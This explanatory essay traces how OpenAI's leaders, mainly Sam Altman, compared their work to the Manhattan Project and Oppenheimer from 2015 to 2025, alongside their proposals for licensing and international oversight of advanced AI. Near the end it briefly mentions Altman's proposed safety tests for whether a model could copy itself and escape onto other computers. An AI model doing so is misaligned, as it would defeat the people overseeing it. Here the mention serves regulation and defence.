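# How OpenAI's leaders compared their work to Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project, 2019–2025

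## The Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer and OpenAI

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Its leaders, above all its chief executive Sam Altman, have repeatedly compared their work to the Manhattan Project, the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Altman made the best-known comparison over dinner with Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, in the summer of 2019, and the paper printed it in 2023. He has also invoked J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs.

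Comparing work to the Manhattan Project can mean several things, depending on which part of the history the speaker has in mind. The project was a response to a threat and an enormous feat of engineering. It also produced bombs that killed a great many people, and the US government later revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

### The wartime project

The Manhattan Project grew out of a letter that Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and said he believed the German government was supporting research on the subject. Szilard and two other refugee physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, felt they had a duty to tell Americans that Hitler might get such a weapon first and would use it. According to the Department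 of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe and took more than two months after receiving the letter to meet his friend Alexander Sachs, an economist, who briefed him on it on 11 October. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next morning and within about a week had set up a committee to study uranium.

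In his letter, Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and asked the American government to support research into the same weapon. The scientists most frightened of the bomb were therefore among the first to ask the government to look into it.

Scientists dominated the effort for more than two years, until Roosevelt brought in the Army Corps of Engineers in 1942, which knew how to build large plants quickly and keep them secret. After that, according to an account published by OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information, the scientists played a supporting role in the army's construction enterprise. The project was formally established on 13 August 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it got its name because the Corps named its districts after cities and the first offices were at 270 Broadway in Manhattan.

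General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. The Department of War's *Army General and Physicist Helped Usher in the Atomic Age* credits him with approving the production sites, directing their construction, running the intelligence work on the German bomb effort and, in 1945, selecting the targets. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico turned the material into weapons. According to the Department of Energy, the project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

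Oppenheimer ran one of those sites, Los Alamos, and answered to Groves, the soldier in overall charge, who in turn served an elected president. Casual references to "Oppenheimer's Manhattan Project" leave out this chain of command, which matters for any comparison with a private company.

Groves's choice of Oppenheimer, then 38, puzzled people. He was a theorist with little feel for equipment, he had never run anything large, and his left-wing friends and causes alarmed the security staff. Groves later wrote, in a passage that the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* reproduces, that nobody he consulted had shown "any great enthusiasm" for the appointment. The appointment still turned out well. Oppenheimer accepted the army's isolation and secrecy toward the outside world, but inside the laboratory he protected the scientists' freedom to talk to one another across projects and held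 weekly meetings to review progress. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The man under the porkpie hat*, more than 6,000 people lived and worked at the site, and they finished the task in 27 months.

The project lost its original reason when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, which Live Science's *The first atomic bombs* notes was more than two months before the first bomb test. Japan was still fighting, and the project continued. According to the K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project*, Los Alamos scientists tested the first device, a plutonium bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July, American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. By common estimates, the two explosions killed about 120,000 people outright. Tens of thousands more died later, and the Department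 of Energy puts the total at perhaps as many as 300,000, "or even more".

Congress then debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over most of the project's plants and laboratories. The Department of Energy's historians call the project the organisational model for American "big science" in the decades that followed, and note that John F. Kennedy invoked its spirit of commitment when he announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon. Used this way, "Manhattan Project" means an all-out government effort to solve a technical problem, without reference to Hiroshima. A speaker who names the project may be thinking of the effort, the weapon or both.

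### Oppenheimer after Hiroshima

Oppenheimer was a celebrity when he resigned from Los Alamos in October 1945. In 1947 he became director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, and chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. He used his standing to argue for international control of atomic energy, most notably by helping to shape the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946.

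His most consequential advice concerned the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction, and since engineers could always add more fuel, only the difficulty of delivering it limited its power. In October 1949 the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member endorsed it. Oppenheimer and five colleagues signed an annex warning that the super "might become a weapon of genocide" and saying that it "should never be produced". In a separate annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The committee was not arguing for disarmament,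 since the same report urged the Commission to produce more fissionable material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The annex opposed the programme itself, although short biographies usually describe Oppenheimer as an opponent of a crash programme. In the 1954 testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer asked him whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme, and he answered, "No. It opposed the program." He also testified that he and his colleagues had told the Commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. His opposition softened when a new design made a workable weapon likely. He called the design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. The government had by then overruled the committee, whose advice the weapons scientist Herbert York judged basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

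The 1954 testimony came from a hearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, held at the height of the anti-communist campaigns. The case centred on his past left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June the Commission revoked his clearance, 32 hours before it would have expired, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The decision permanently ended his role in government policy. President Lyndon Johnson gave him the Enrico Fermi Award, the Commission's highest honour, in 1963, and he died in 1967.

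This makes Oppenheimer's name ambiguous to borrow, and the National Park Service's *The Life & Legacy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* calls him "a controversial figure to this day". His name can evoke the achievement of the 27 months at Los Alamos. It can also evoke guilt, because of the moral ambivalence he expressed after the war, which cultureNOW's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes, and the line of Hindu scripture he connected with the first test, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", which the learning site Rumie quotes at the head of its lesson on him. People who feel that governments punish experts for unwelcome advice can point to his 1954 hearing.

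His fame also faded after the post-war years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, until a biography and the film based on it made his name recognisable again. The biography, *American Prometheus* by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin, came out in 2005, and Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023. People who heard an allusion to Oppenheimer in 2019 had therefore, on the whole, thought about him much less than audiences in late 2023 had.

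### OpenAI and its goal

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its co-chairs were Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research. Donors including Altman, Musk, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud-computing business pledged $1 billion, although OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) presented the venture as an attempt to build artificial intelligence "that won't leave humans behind".

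In OpenAI's founding announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They also promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, whereas wartime Los Alamos worked in secret. OpenAI qualified this promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, saying it expected to publish less of its research in future for reasons of safety and security.

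The Charter also contains OpenAI's official definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's goal. In plain terms, AGI is an AI system able to do the intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI defines it more narrowly, in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, traces one early definition to a 1997 discussion of international security, where the term meant systems that could take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, proposed a scale of five levels instead of a single threshold. According to The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI added the requirement that the systems be capable of earning early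 investors about $100 billion.

People don't agree on what would count as achieving AGI. In July 2019, Metz wrote in a New York Times article, reprinted by The Irish Times as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*, that most experts expected AGI to take decades or even centuries, if it came at all. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told him, "We are no closer to AGI than we have ever been." Altman conceded that OpenAI might never achieve AGI.

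OpenAI believed that progress depended on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and that this would cost billions of dollars. A nonprofit could not easily raise that much, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with limited returns, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Musk had left that board in February 2018. Altman was now chief executive, Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. According to an explanation quoted by TechCrunch, Sutskever and Brockman led the research and technology while Altman helped with "other aspects of management".

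In July, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a partnership to build supercomputers for it. Altman said in the announcement that creating AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". Most of the investment would go on computing power, he told Metz, and Microsoft would eventually become OpenAI's only supplier of it. When Altman likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project that summer, the company had about 100 employees and no commercial product.

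Wide public attention came later, with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI called it a "research release" and seems to have expected little. According to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would try the program in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people had used it within five days. From then on, Altman made his remarks about atomic bombs as one of the best-known executives in the world.

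Altman was chief executive from 2019 through 2025, except for a short break in November 2023 after the nonprofit's board dismissed him. Brockman later became president. In May 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever signed "Governance of superintelligence", a post about controlling AI far more capable than people in most fields. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman and Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, abandoned a plan to release the business from the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, which Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes as a fairly new structure that lets a company put other goals ahead of profit.

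There are three main explanations for why OpenAI's leaders kept comparing their work to the Manhattan Project. One is that they wanted to warn people of the danger and bring what they were building under outside control. Another is that they were creating a founder mythology, in which the head of a company becomes a figure of historic destiny. A third is that they were claiming for a private firm the importance, money or protection that a state gives its own programmes.

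## What OpenAI's leaders said, and when it became public

The evidence comes mainly from four remarks by Altman, which became public out of order. The earliest, in a private 2015 email, came out nine years later through a lawsuit. The article describing his 2019 dinner with Metz appeared almost four years after the dinner. People who argued in 2023 about what Altman meant by the comparison therefore didn't know that he had used it before OpenAI existed.

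| Date of the remark | Setting and audience | Subject | Date it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Private email to Elon Musk | A proposed "Manhattan Project for AI" | 2024, through a lawsuit |
| Summer 2019 | Dinner with Cade Metz in San Francisco | OpenAI's ambition and the scale of the Manhattan Project | 31 March 2023 |
| 22 July 2023 | Post on Twitter, now X | The film *Oppenheimer* | The same day |
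| July 2025 | Theo Von's podcast, at OpenAI's office | Scientists who wonder what they have made | 23 July 2025 |

The 2023 post fits less well than the others, since Altman was writing about a film and did not mention AI.

### The 2015 email

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015, when he was running Y Combinator and OpenAI's launch was more than six months away. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Altman said he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI".

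Altman thought he could get many of the top 50 or so people to work on the project. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied within two hours, "Probably worth a conversation".

Altman gave no argument in the email for his claim that AI was unstoppable. Even if the claim is true, the number of laboratories racing to build AI could affect how soon it arrives and how carefully it is built. A new laboratory that hires many of the best people adds a competitor, so Altman's proposal makes sense only if the new laboratory would behave better than Google, and by enough to outweigh any added haste. He offered the nonprofit structure as a reason to expect better behaviour, but he did not discuss whether the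 laboratory would speed up the race.

Szilard and Einstein had reasoned similarly in 1939, but they feared that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first, while Altman was worried about Google.

In this email, Altman used the Manhattan Project as a model for concentrating talent. He didn't mention weapons or secrecy, and he proposed to give the result to the world. Only his opening question about stopping AI suggests danger, since few people would ask it unless they thought AI might do harm.

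On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. He wanted to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. The project would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California. Researchers would receive a stake in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Groves and Oppenheimer had worked under an elected president, but under Altman's plan five private citizens, four of them billionaires, would have had the final say.

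The email became public because Musk later sued Altman. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes messages from public records, cites the 2024 case *Musk v. Altman* as the source. The publisher's searchable archive, Tech Emails, lists the email among the 2026 documents from the same dispute.

This is the best-documented of Altman's comparisons because it survives in his own words, with a date and a time, rather than in a reporter's account. He also wrote it in private, so he is unlikely to have invented it for the press. But it was part of a sales pitch to Musk, a very rich man whose help he wanted, and the mention of Google was likely to appeal to Musk. In an email of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk of his worry that "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google-owned DeepMind. If Musk already had this worry in 2015,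 Altman had named the rival most likely to persuade him.

### The 2019 dinner

Metz (2023) reported the best-known comparison in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*. Metz wrote that he first met Altman in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Over dinner near his San Francisco home, Altman showed Metz the Microsoft contract on his phone.

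Later, over sweet wine, Altman compared his company to the Manhattan Project, calling the wartime effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". Metz wrote that he said it "as if he were chatting about tomorrow's weather forecast".

Only those thirteen words of the comparison are Altman's own, and they concern scale and ambition. Altman measured the Manhattan Project against OpenAI, then a small company, when most people would have done the reverse. The phrase "we aspire to" softens this a little, because it describes what OpenAI hoped to become. Nothing in the quoted words suggests that Altman was worried.

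According to Metz, Altman believed that AGI would bring unprecedented wealth, but also feared that OpenAI's technology could spread disinformation, undercut the job market or even destroy the world as we know it. *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (apicciano, 2023), a post on a City University of New York blog, reprints the passage in which Altman told Metz: "I try to be upfront. Am I doing something good? Or really bad?" Metz added that in 2019 this had sounded like science fiction.

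Altman also brought up Oppenheimer himself. newscontroller's *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023), a blog's copy of a Business Insider report on Metz's article, gives the line as "Technology happens because it is possible". Altman was paraphrasing a speech Oppenheimer gave in 1945. In his email to Musk four years before the dinner, Altman had said that nobody could stop AI. At the dinner he gave a general rule that would imply this, citing Oppenheimer.

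At the dinner, he also pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April. He may have said this more than once, since New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) reported that he "had noted for reporters", in the plural, that they shared a birthday. However, the passage names only one reporter, Metz.

All these remarks rest on Metz's account. He was there, covered AI for a living, and put the key phrases in quotation marks, but he published them almost four years later, so they are weaker evidence than a timestamped email. Fox Business asked OpenAI about the comparison for *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) and got no immediate reply. Business Insider didn't get one either, though it had sent its request outside normal working hours.

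### Why the date is easy to get wrong

The New York Times wrote about the Microsoft deal in July 2019, and The Irish Times ran the article through The New York Times's news service. The article almost certainly opens with the same dinner. A waitress approaches the table, and Altman holds up his phone to show a contract with the figure "$1,000,000,000" typed into it. Altman had signed the contract in early July, so the dinner probably took place that month, before the article appeared.

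The Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer and the birthday do not appear in that article. Readers in 2019 instead saw a comparison by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who likened the pursuit of AGI to his company's work on quantum computers, machines that would be exponentially faster than today's. He said that companies needed such "high-ambition North Stars". Altman alluded to concerns that AGI could spin out of human control and called this "one of the most important societal challenges we face".

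In 2019 Metz wrote that Altman had spent the last 30 days negotiating the contract, but in 2023 he wrote that Altman had spent "the last several months" on it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the Manhattan Project remark, but it does show that the 2023 article was a retelling and that its incidental details can't all be taken literally.

Newspapers sometimes shorten articles from a news service, so the copy in The Irish Times is not enough to establish what the New York Times printed. But the reaction in 2023 supports the same conclusion. Fox Business and Business Insider both reported the comparison as news and traced it to Metz's new article about an old conversation.

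Metz may have published the remarks earlier in *Genius Makers*, his 2021 history of the AI industry and the people who built it. Neither of those 2023 reports mentioned the book, which suggests that the comparison was new to their writers, though it could still have appeared in print before. If the book does contain any of the dinner remarks, they became public two years sooner, but still long after Altman made them.

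The New York Times published the comparison on Friday 31 March 2023. OpenAI had been little known when Altman made the remark, but ChatGPT, released four months before the article, was now one of the most discussed products in the world, and readers took his boast about ambition as a statement about nuclear weapons. That same week, more than a thousand people, including Musk, had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. On the day the article appeared, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT in the country.

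Business Insider's headline kept to the sense of the quotation, reporting that Altman had compared the "scale" of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project. Fox Business's headline reported that he had compared AI research to the "dawn of nuclear warfare", but he did not make that comparison in the words Metz quoted.

In the same article, Altman tried to calm people down. Fox Business quoted him as calling the excitement about AI systems "totally out of control for the short term," even if everything he hoped for proved right in the long run. Kelly Sims, a partner at the investment firm Thrive Capital who had advised him at OpenAI, told Metz, "In a single conversation, he is both sides of the debate club." Altman made the Manhattan Project remark in 2019, before he became the cautious executive of spring 2023. The public did not read it until 2023, so it could not have influenced public opinion before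 then. But he said it to a reporter at a dinner he had proposed, and he must have known that Metz might print it.

### The 2023 post about the film

The film *Oppenheimer* opened in American cinemas on Friday 21 July 2023. According to New York Magazine, Altman asked his Twitter followers that day to choose between it and *Barbie*, the other big film of the weekend. *Oppenheimer* won by 83 per cent to 17. He replied that he was going with "OPpENhAImer", whose capital letters spell "OPENAI". The joke links his company to the physicist more directly than anything he wrote about the film afterwards.

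The next morning, 22 July, he posted that he had hoped the film "would inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", but that it "really missed the mark on that" (post embedded in LatestLY, 2023). He added, "let's get that movie made!", and suggested that *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had "managed to do this for startup founders".

Musk answered "Indeed". Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about quantum computing and AI, replied that the Manhattan Project seemed to him "a tragedy of our species, not a triumph", and that history would probably remember Oppenheimer as a villain. Another user wrote his reply as a chatbot prompt asking for a new version of the script that would make viewers want to study physics. NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* (2023) reported that some people agreed with Altman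 and many did not, and quoted one who wanted a film to teach children "about the pitfalls of AI".

The mockery was understandable, since the film shows a man building a terrible weapon and then suffering for it, and hardly anyone would expect that to make children want to follow him. 4gravitons' *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023), a post on a physics blog, made this point but defended half of what Altman had said. It argued that *The Social Network* does not flatter its characters either, yet seems to have moved some people to start companies, because audiences enjoy imagining that they have the power and ability of a clever, ruthless hero. On this view, a dark film can still draw people into a field, so Altman's hope was less silly than it looked.

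The post is weak evidence about the comparison with the bomb. Altman did not mention OpenAI, AI or any danger, and he wrote as someone who wants more young people to go into science. At most, it shows that in 2023 he still associated Oppenheimer with achievement, although the film about him dwelt on regret.

New York Magazine gave the post more weight. Its profile of Altman said a careful reader of his statements would find the post confusing, because he had been drawing parallels between himself and Oppenheimer "for many years" and must have known how the story ended. That may be fair, but the two examples it gave were the birthday and the line about technology, and the second came from Metz's article. The magazine also wrote that Altman had been linking himself with Oppenheimer throughout his tour of 22 countries that spring. It described him talking on the tour about the risk that AI might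 destroy humanity and calling for a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea also found in the 2023 governance post. That proposal compares AI with nuclear technology, but whether Altman was also comparing himself with Oppenheimer is a matter of interpretation. The magazine quoted nothing from the tour in which he used Oppenheimer's name.

Altman also said in the profile that he had "so much sympathy" for the point that a venture like OpenAI is "supposed to be a government project". This bears more directly on the Manhattan Project than the film post does, because he was conceding that the original project had belonged to a state, a fact his "Manhattan Project for AI" email had left out.

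### The 2025 podcast

In July 2025 the comedian Theo Von interviewed Altman at OpenAI's San Francisco office for episode *#599* of his podcast, This Past Weekend, released on 23 July. The conversation was friendly. They talked first about Von's chair, which had collapsed under him at the presidential inauguration, and then about Altman's four-month-old son, who Altman said would never be smarter than an AI.

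Altman returned to the atomic bomb in this conversation. *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, an article on the financial news site Benzinga, quotes him as saying that the history of science has moments when scientists look at what they have made and ask, "what have we done?" According to Benzinga, he meant that researchers sometimes feel the same moral weight as those who witnessed the first nuclear test in 1945.

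He then told Von that nobody could predict the future and that AI was an amazing new technology. "Maybe a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb," he said, was the transistor, which scientists discovered a few years later. Transistors, the tiny electronic switches in computer chips, changed almost everything, but gradually and without the bomb's destruction. Someone who expects AI to be like the transistor can believe that it will transform the world without threatening to destroy it.

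Benzinga's headline says Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project and adds that "He's Not Joking About the Risks". Only the body of the article mentions that Altman himself also offered a gentler comparison, to the transistor.

When Altman made the comparison to the bomb, he could have meant his company, its next product or AI as a whole. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reported that he compared "AI development" to the scientists at the Trinity test. It covered GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, as a separate subject, reporting that Altman had tried the model on a question he could not answer himself. In the interview, Von also joked that an energy drink might speed up the work on GPT-5, and Altman said he thought the model was "going to be great".

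That is the most plausible reading. The words Benzinga quotes mention a "new technology" but neither OpenAI nor GPT-5. That phrase fits AI as a whole much better than one version of a chatbot, and the transistor was also a technology, not a company. OpenAI's researchers are included as some of the scientists who might ask what they have done. But both outlets described the link between AI and the Trinity test partly in their own words, so this reading is less certain than the wording of the quotations.

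*Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025), an article in Fortune, described another part of the interview, in which Von asked whether the industry should slow down. Altman spoke of a race and, in Fortune's summary, said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly someone else would, and AI might end up outside the control of those who thought hardest about its effects on society. He had made the same argument to Musk about Google in the 2015 email, but OpenAI had since become one of the leaders that others were racing to beat. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first draft and that an editor had checked it, so the summary is a more reliable guide to Altman's general meaning than to his phrasing. According to Benzinga, which quotes him directly, Altman also told Von that there was "a race to get somewhere", but that people didn't agree on where.

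### Brockman and Sutskever

The remarks that made the comparison well known are all Altman's, including those in his 2015 email and at the 2019 dinner. Brockman and Sutskever co-signed the 2023 governance post, which contains a nuclear analogy, but this record has no comparable remark by either man alone. Either may have mentioned the bomb in one of his many talks or interviews.

The two men did write about their work in grand terms. On 20 September 2017 they sent Musk and Altman a long email about who should control the company. It became public through the same lawsuit as Altman's 2015 message. They called the negotiations the highest-stakes conversation they had ever taken part in, and wrote that if the project succeeded, it would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They also admitted that they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean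 for the world. The subject had seemed "so hubristic" that they had not seriously considered "the implications of success".

In that email, they warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and said that OpenAI existed partly to prevent such a dictatorship. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

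## The case that the comparisons were warnings

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. Americans had been dying in car crashes for decades before the country had a federal agency for car safety. This more or less works because a society that survives its mistakes can learn from them. Someone who thinks a technology could do irreparable harm the first time it seriously fails has to ask for rules before there is an accident to point to.

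Someone warning about a dangerous technology needs a precedent, and the atomic bomb is the one people know. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Governments then spent decades negotiating treaties and inspections that might have been easier to agree on before the weapons existed. If the comparisons were warnings, Altman and his colleagues invoked this history to show listeners the size of the danger and a possible remedy.

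Altman expressed such fears before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, three months before he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of a May 2023 hearing, records Senator Richard Blumenthal reading the sentence back to him. Altman had no AI laboratory to promote when he wrote it, so it is good evidence that his worry was real.

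However, he said little about danger in the remarks that named the Manhattan Project. He wrote to Musk mostly about talent, and he talked to Metz about ambition. He didn't speak of scientists alarmed by what they had made until the 2025 podcast. The best evidence that the comparisons were warnings comes from two occasions in May 2023, when he asked for controls modelled on nuclear ones without mentioning the Manhattan Project.

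### The 2023 governance post

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made the argument most fully in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any earlier technology, for good and for ill. They wrote that "given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

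They named nuclear energy as "a commonly used historical example" of a technology with this property, and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as another. They did not mention the bomb, which is slightly odd because a nuclear war might end civilisation and an accident at a power station could not. Their sentence makes most sense if "nuclear energy" includes the weapons. AI Business, a trade publication, still presented the post as a warning in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*. But if they had mainly wanted to frighten their readers, they would probably have mentioned Hiroshima.

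"Governance of superintelligence" made three proposals. The first was for the leading developers to coordinate so that they could keep the systems safe and society could absorb them smoothly. Major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement up. The post did not explain how anyone would measure a year's improvement, and without a measure the limit would be hard to enforce.

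The joint project resembles the Manhattan Project more than anything else in the post does, although several governments would share it in peacetime. Altman may have become less keen on the idea since. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*, he warned against "centralisation of this technology in one company or country". He could hold both views, since a project run by many governments would not belong to one country, but his emphasis was clearly different.

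The second proposal was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would cover any effort above a certain level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards and restrict how widely they released a system. The authors thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this practical. They suggested that companies could begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then make them compulsory. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

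Their third proposal was research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called "an open research question". The heads of a company working towards superintelligence were admitting that nobody yet knew how to make one safe. This lack of knowledge limits what inspectors could achieve, since they can only check a system against standards that somebody knows how to write.

The authors also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop weaker systems without licences or audits, because they thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and thought people around the world should decide the limits democratically, but admitted they didn't know how to design such a process.

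The exemption is consistent with reading the comparisons as warnings, since someone worried about a future danger has no reason to burden present products. It also meant that OpenAI gave up little by issuing the warning. The company placed the systems then on the market, including its own, below the threshold, so it was asking for strict rules on products it did not yet sell.

### Altman before the Senate

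Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six days before the post appeared. Senator Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, opened by asking whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or more like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer had not yet been written.

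A few minutes later, Altman said, "We think it can be a printing press moment," and added that everyone would have to work together to make it one. CNN (2023) fairly reported that he had called the AI boom a potential "printing press moment" that needed safeguards. Altman didn't mention the bomb, although a senator had offered him that comparison and he had made it himself privately to Metz.

Altman was milder in front of the senators who could regulate him than he had been in his 2015 blog post. This counts against a simple version of the view that the comparisons were warnings, because if he compared AI to the bomb to alarm people with the power to act, he could hardly have had a better opportunity. He may have worried that senators would dismiss a dramatic comparison or act on it too drastically. He may also have believed, as Hawley did, that the outcome was still open.

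Altman was also slow to describe his fears. Blumenthal read out the line about humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI who was testifying beside him, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but did not mention extinction.

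Marcus later told the senators that he was sitting closer to Altman than he almost ever had, and that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television didn't convey. Marcus was not there to flatter OpenAI, which he had called "largely beholden to Microsoft" in his opening statement. His impression is some evidence that Altman's fear was genuine, though Altman could have been sincere and still made proposals that suited his company.

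Altman was more specific about the remedy. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He would also set safety tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and require audits by independent experts.

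When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest way would be to license any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He said this threshold would have to change, and might have to fall as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the line by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, which he thought would be harder to apply but more accurate. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want to require licences for what existing models could do. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked for "licensing or registration" above a threshold and raised the possibility of joint oversight by several governments.

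The nuclear comparisons at the hearing came mostly from the senators. Lindsey Graham said that the bomb had "put a cloud over humanity" but that nuclear power might help with climate change, and pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence. Peter Welch also compared AI systems to reactors, and Altman called it "a great analogy". Licensing makes sense for a reactor because it is a useful machine that can fail catastrophically, whereas nobody proposed licensing companies to make bombs. Under a licence, the owner keeps the reactor.

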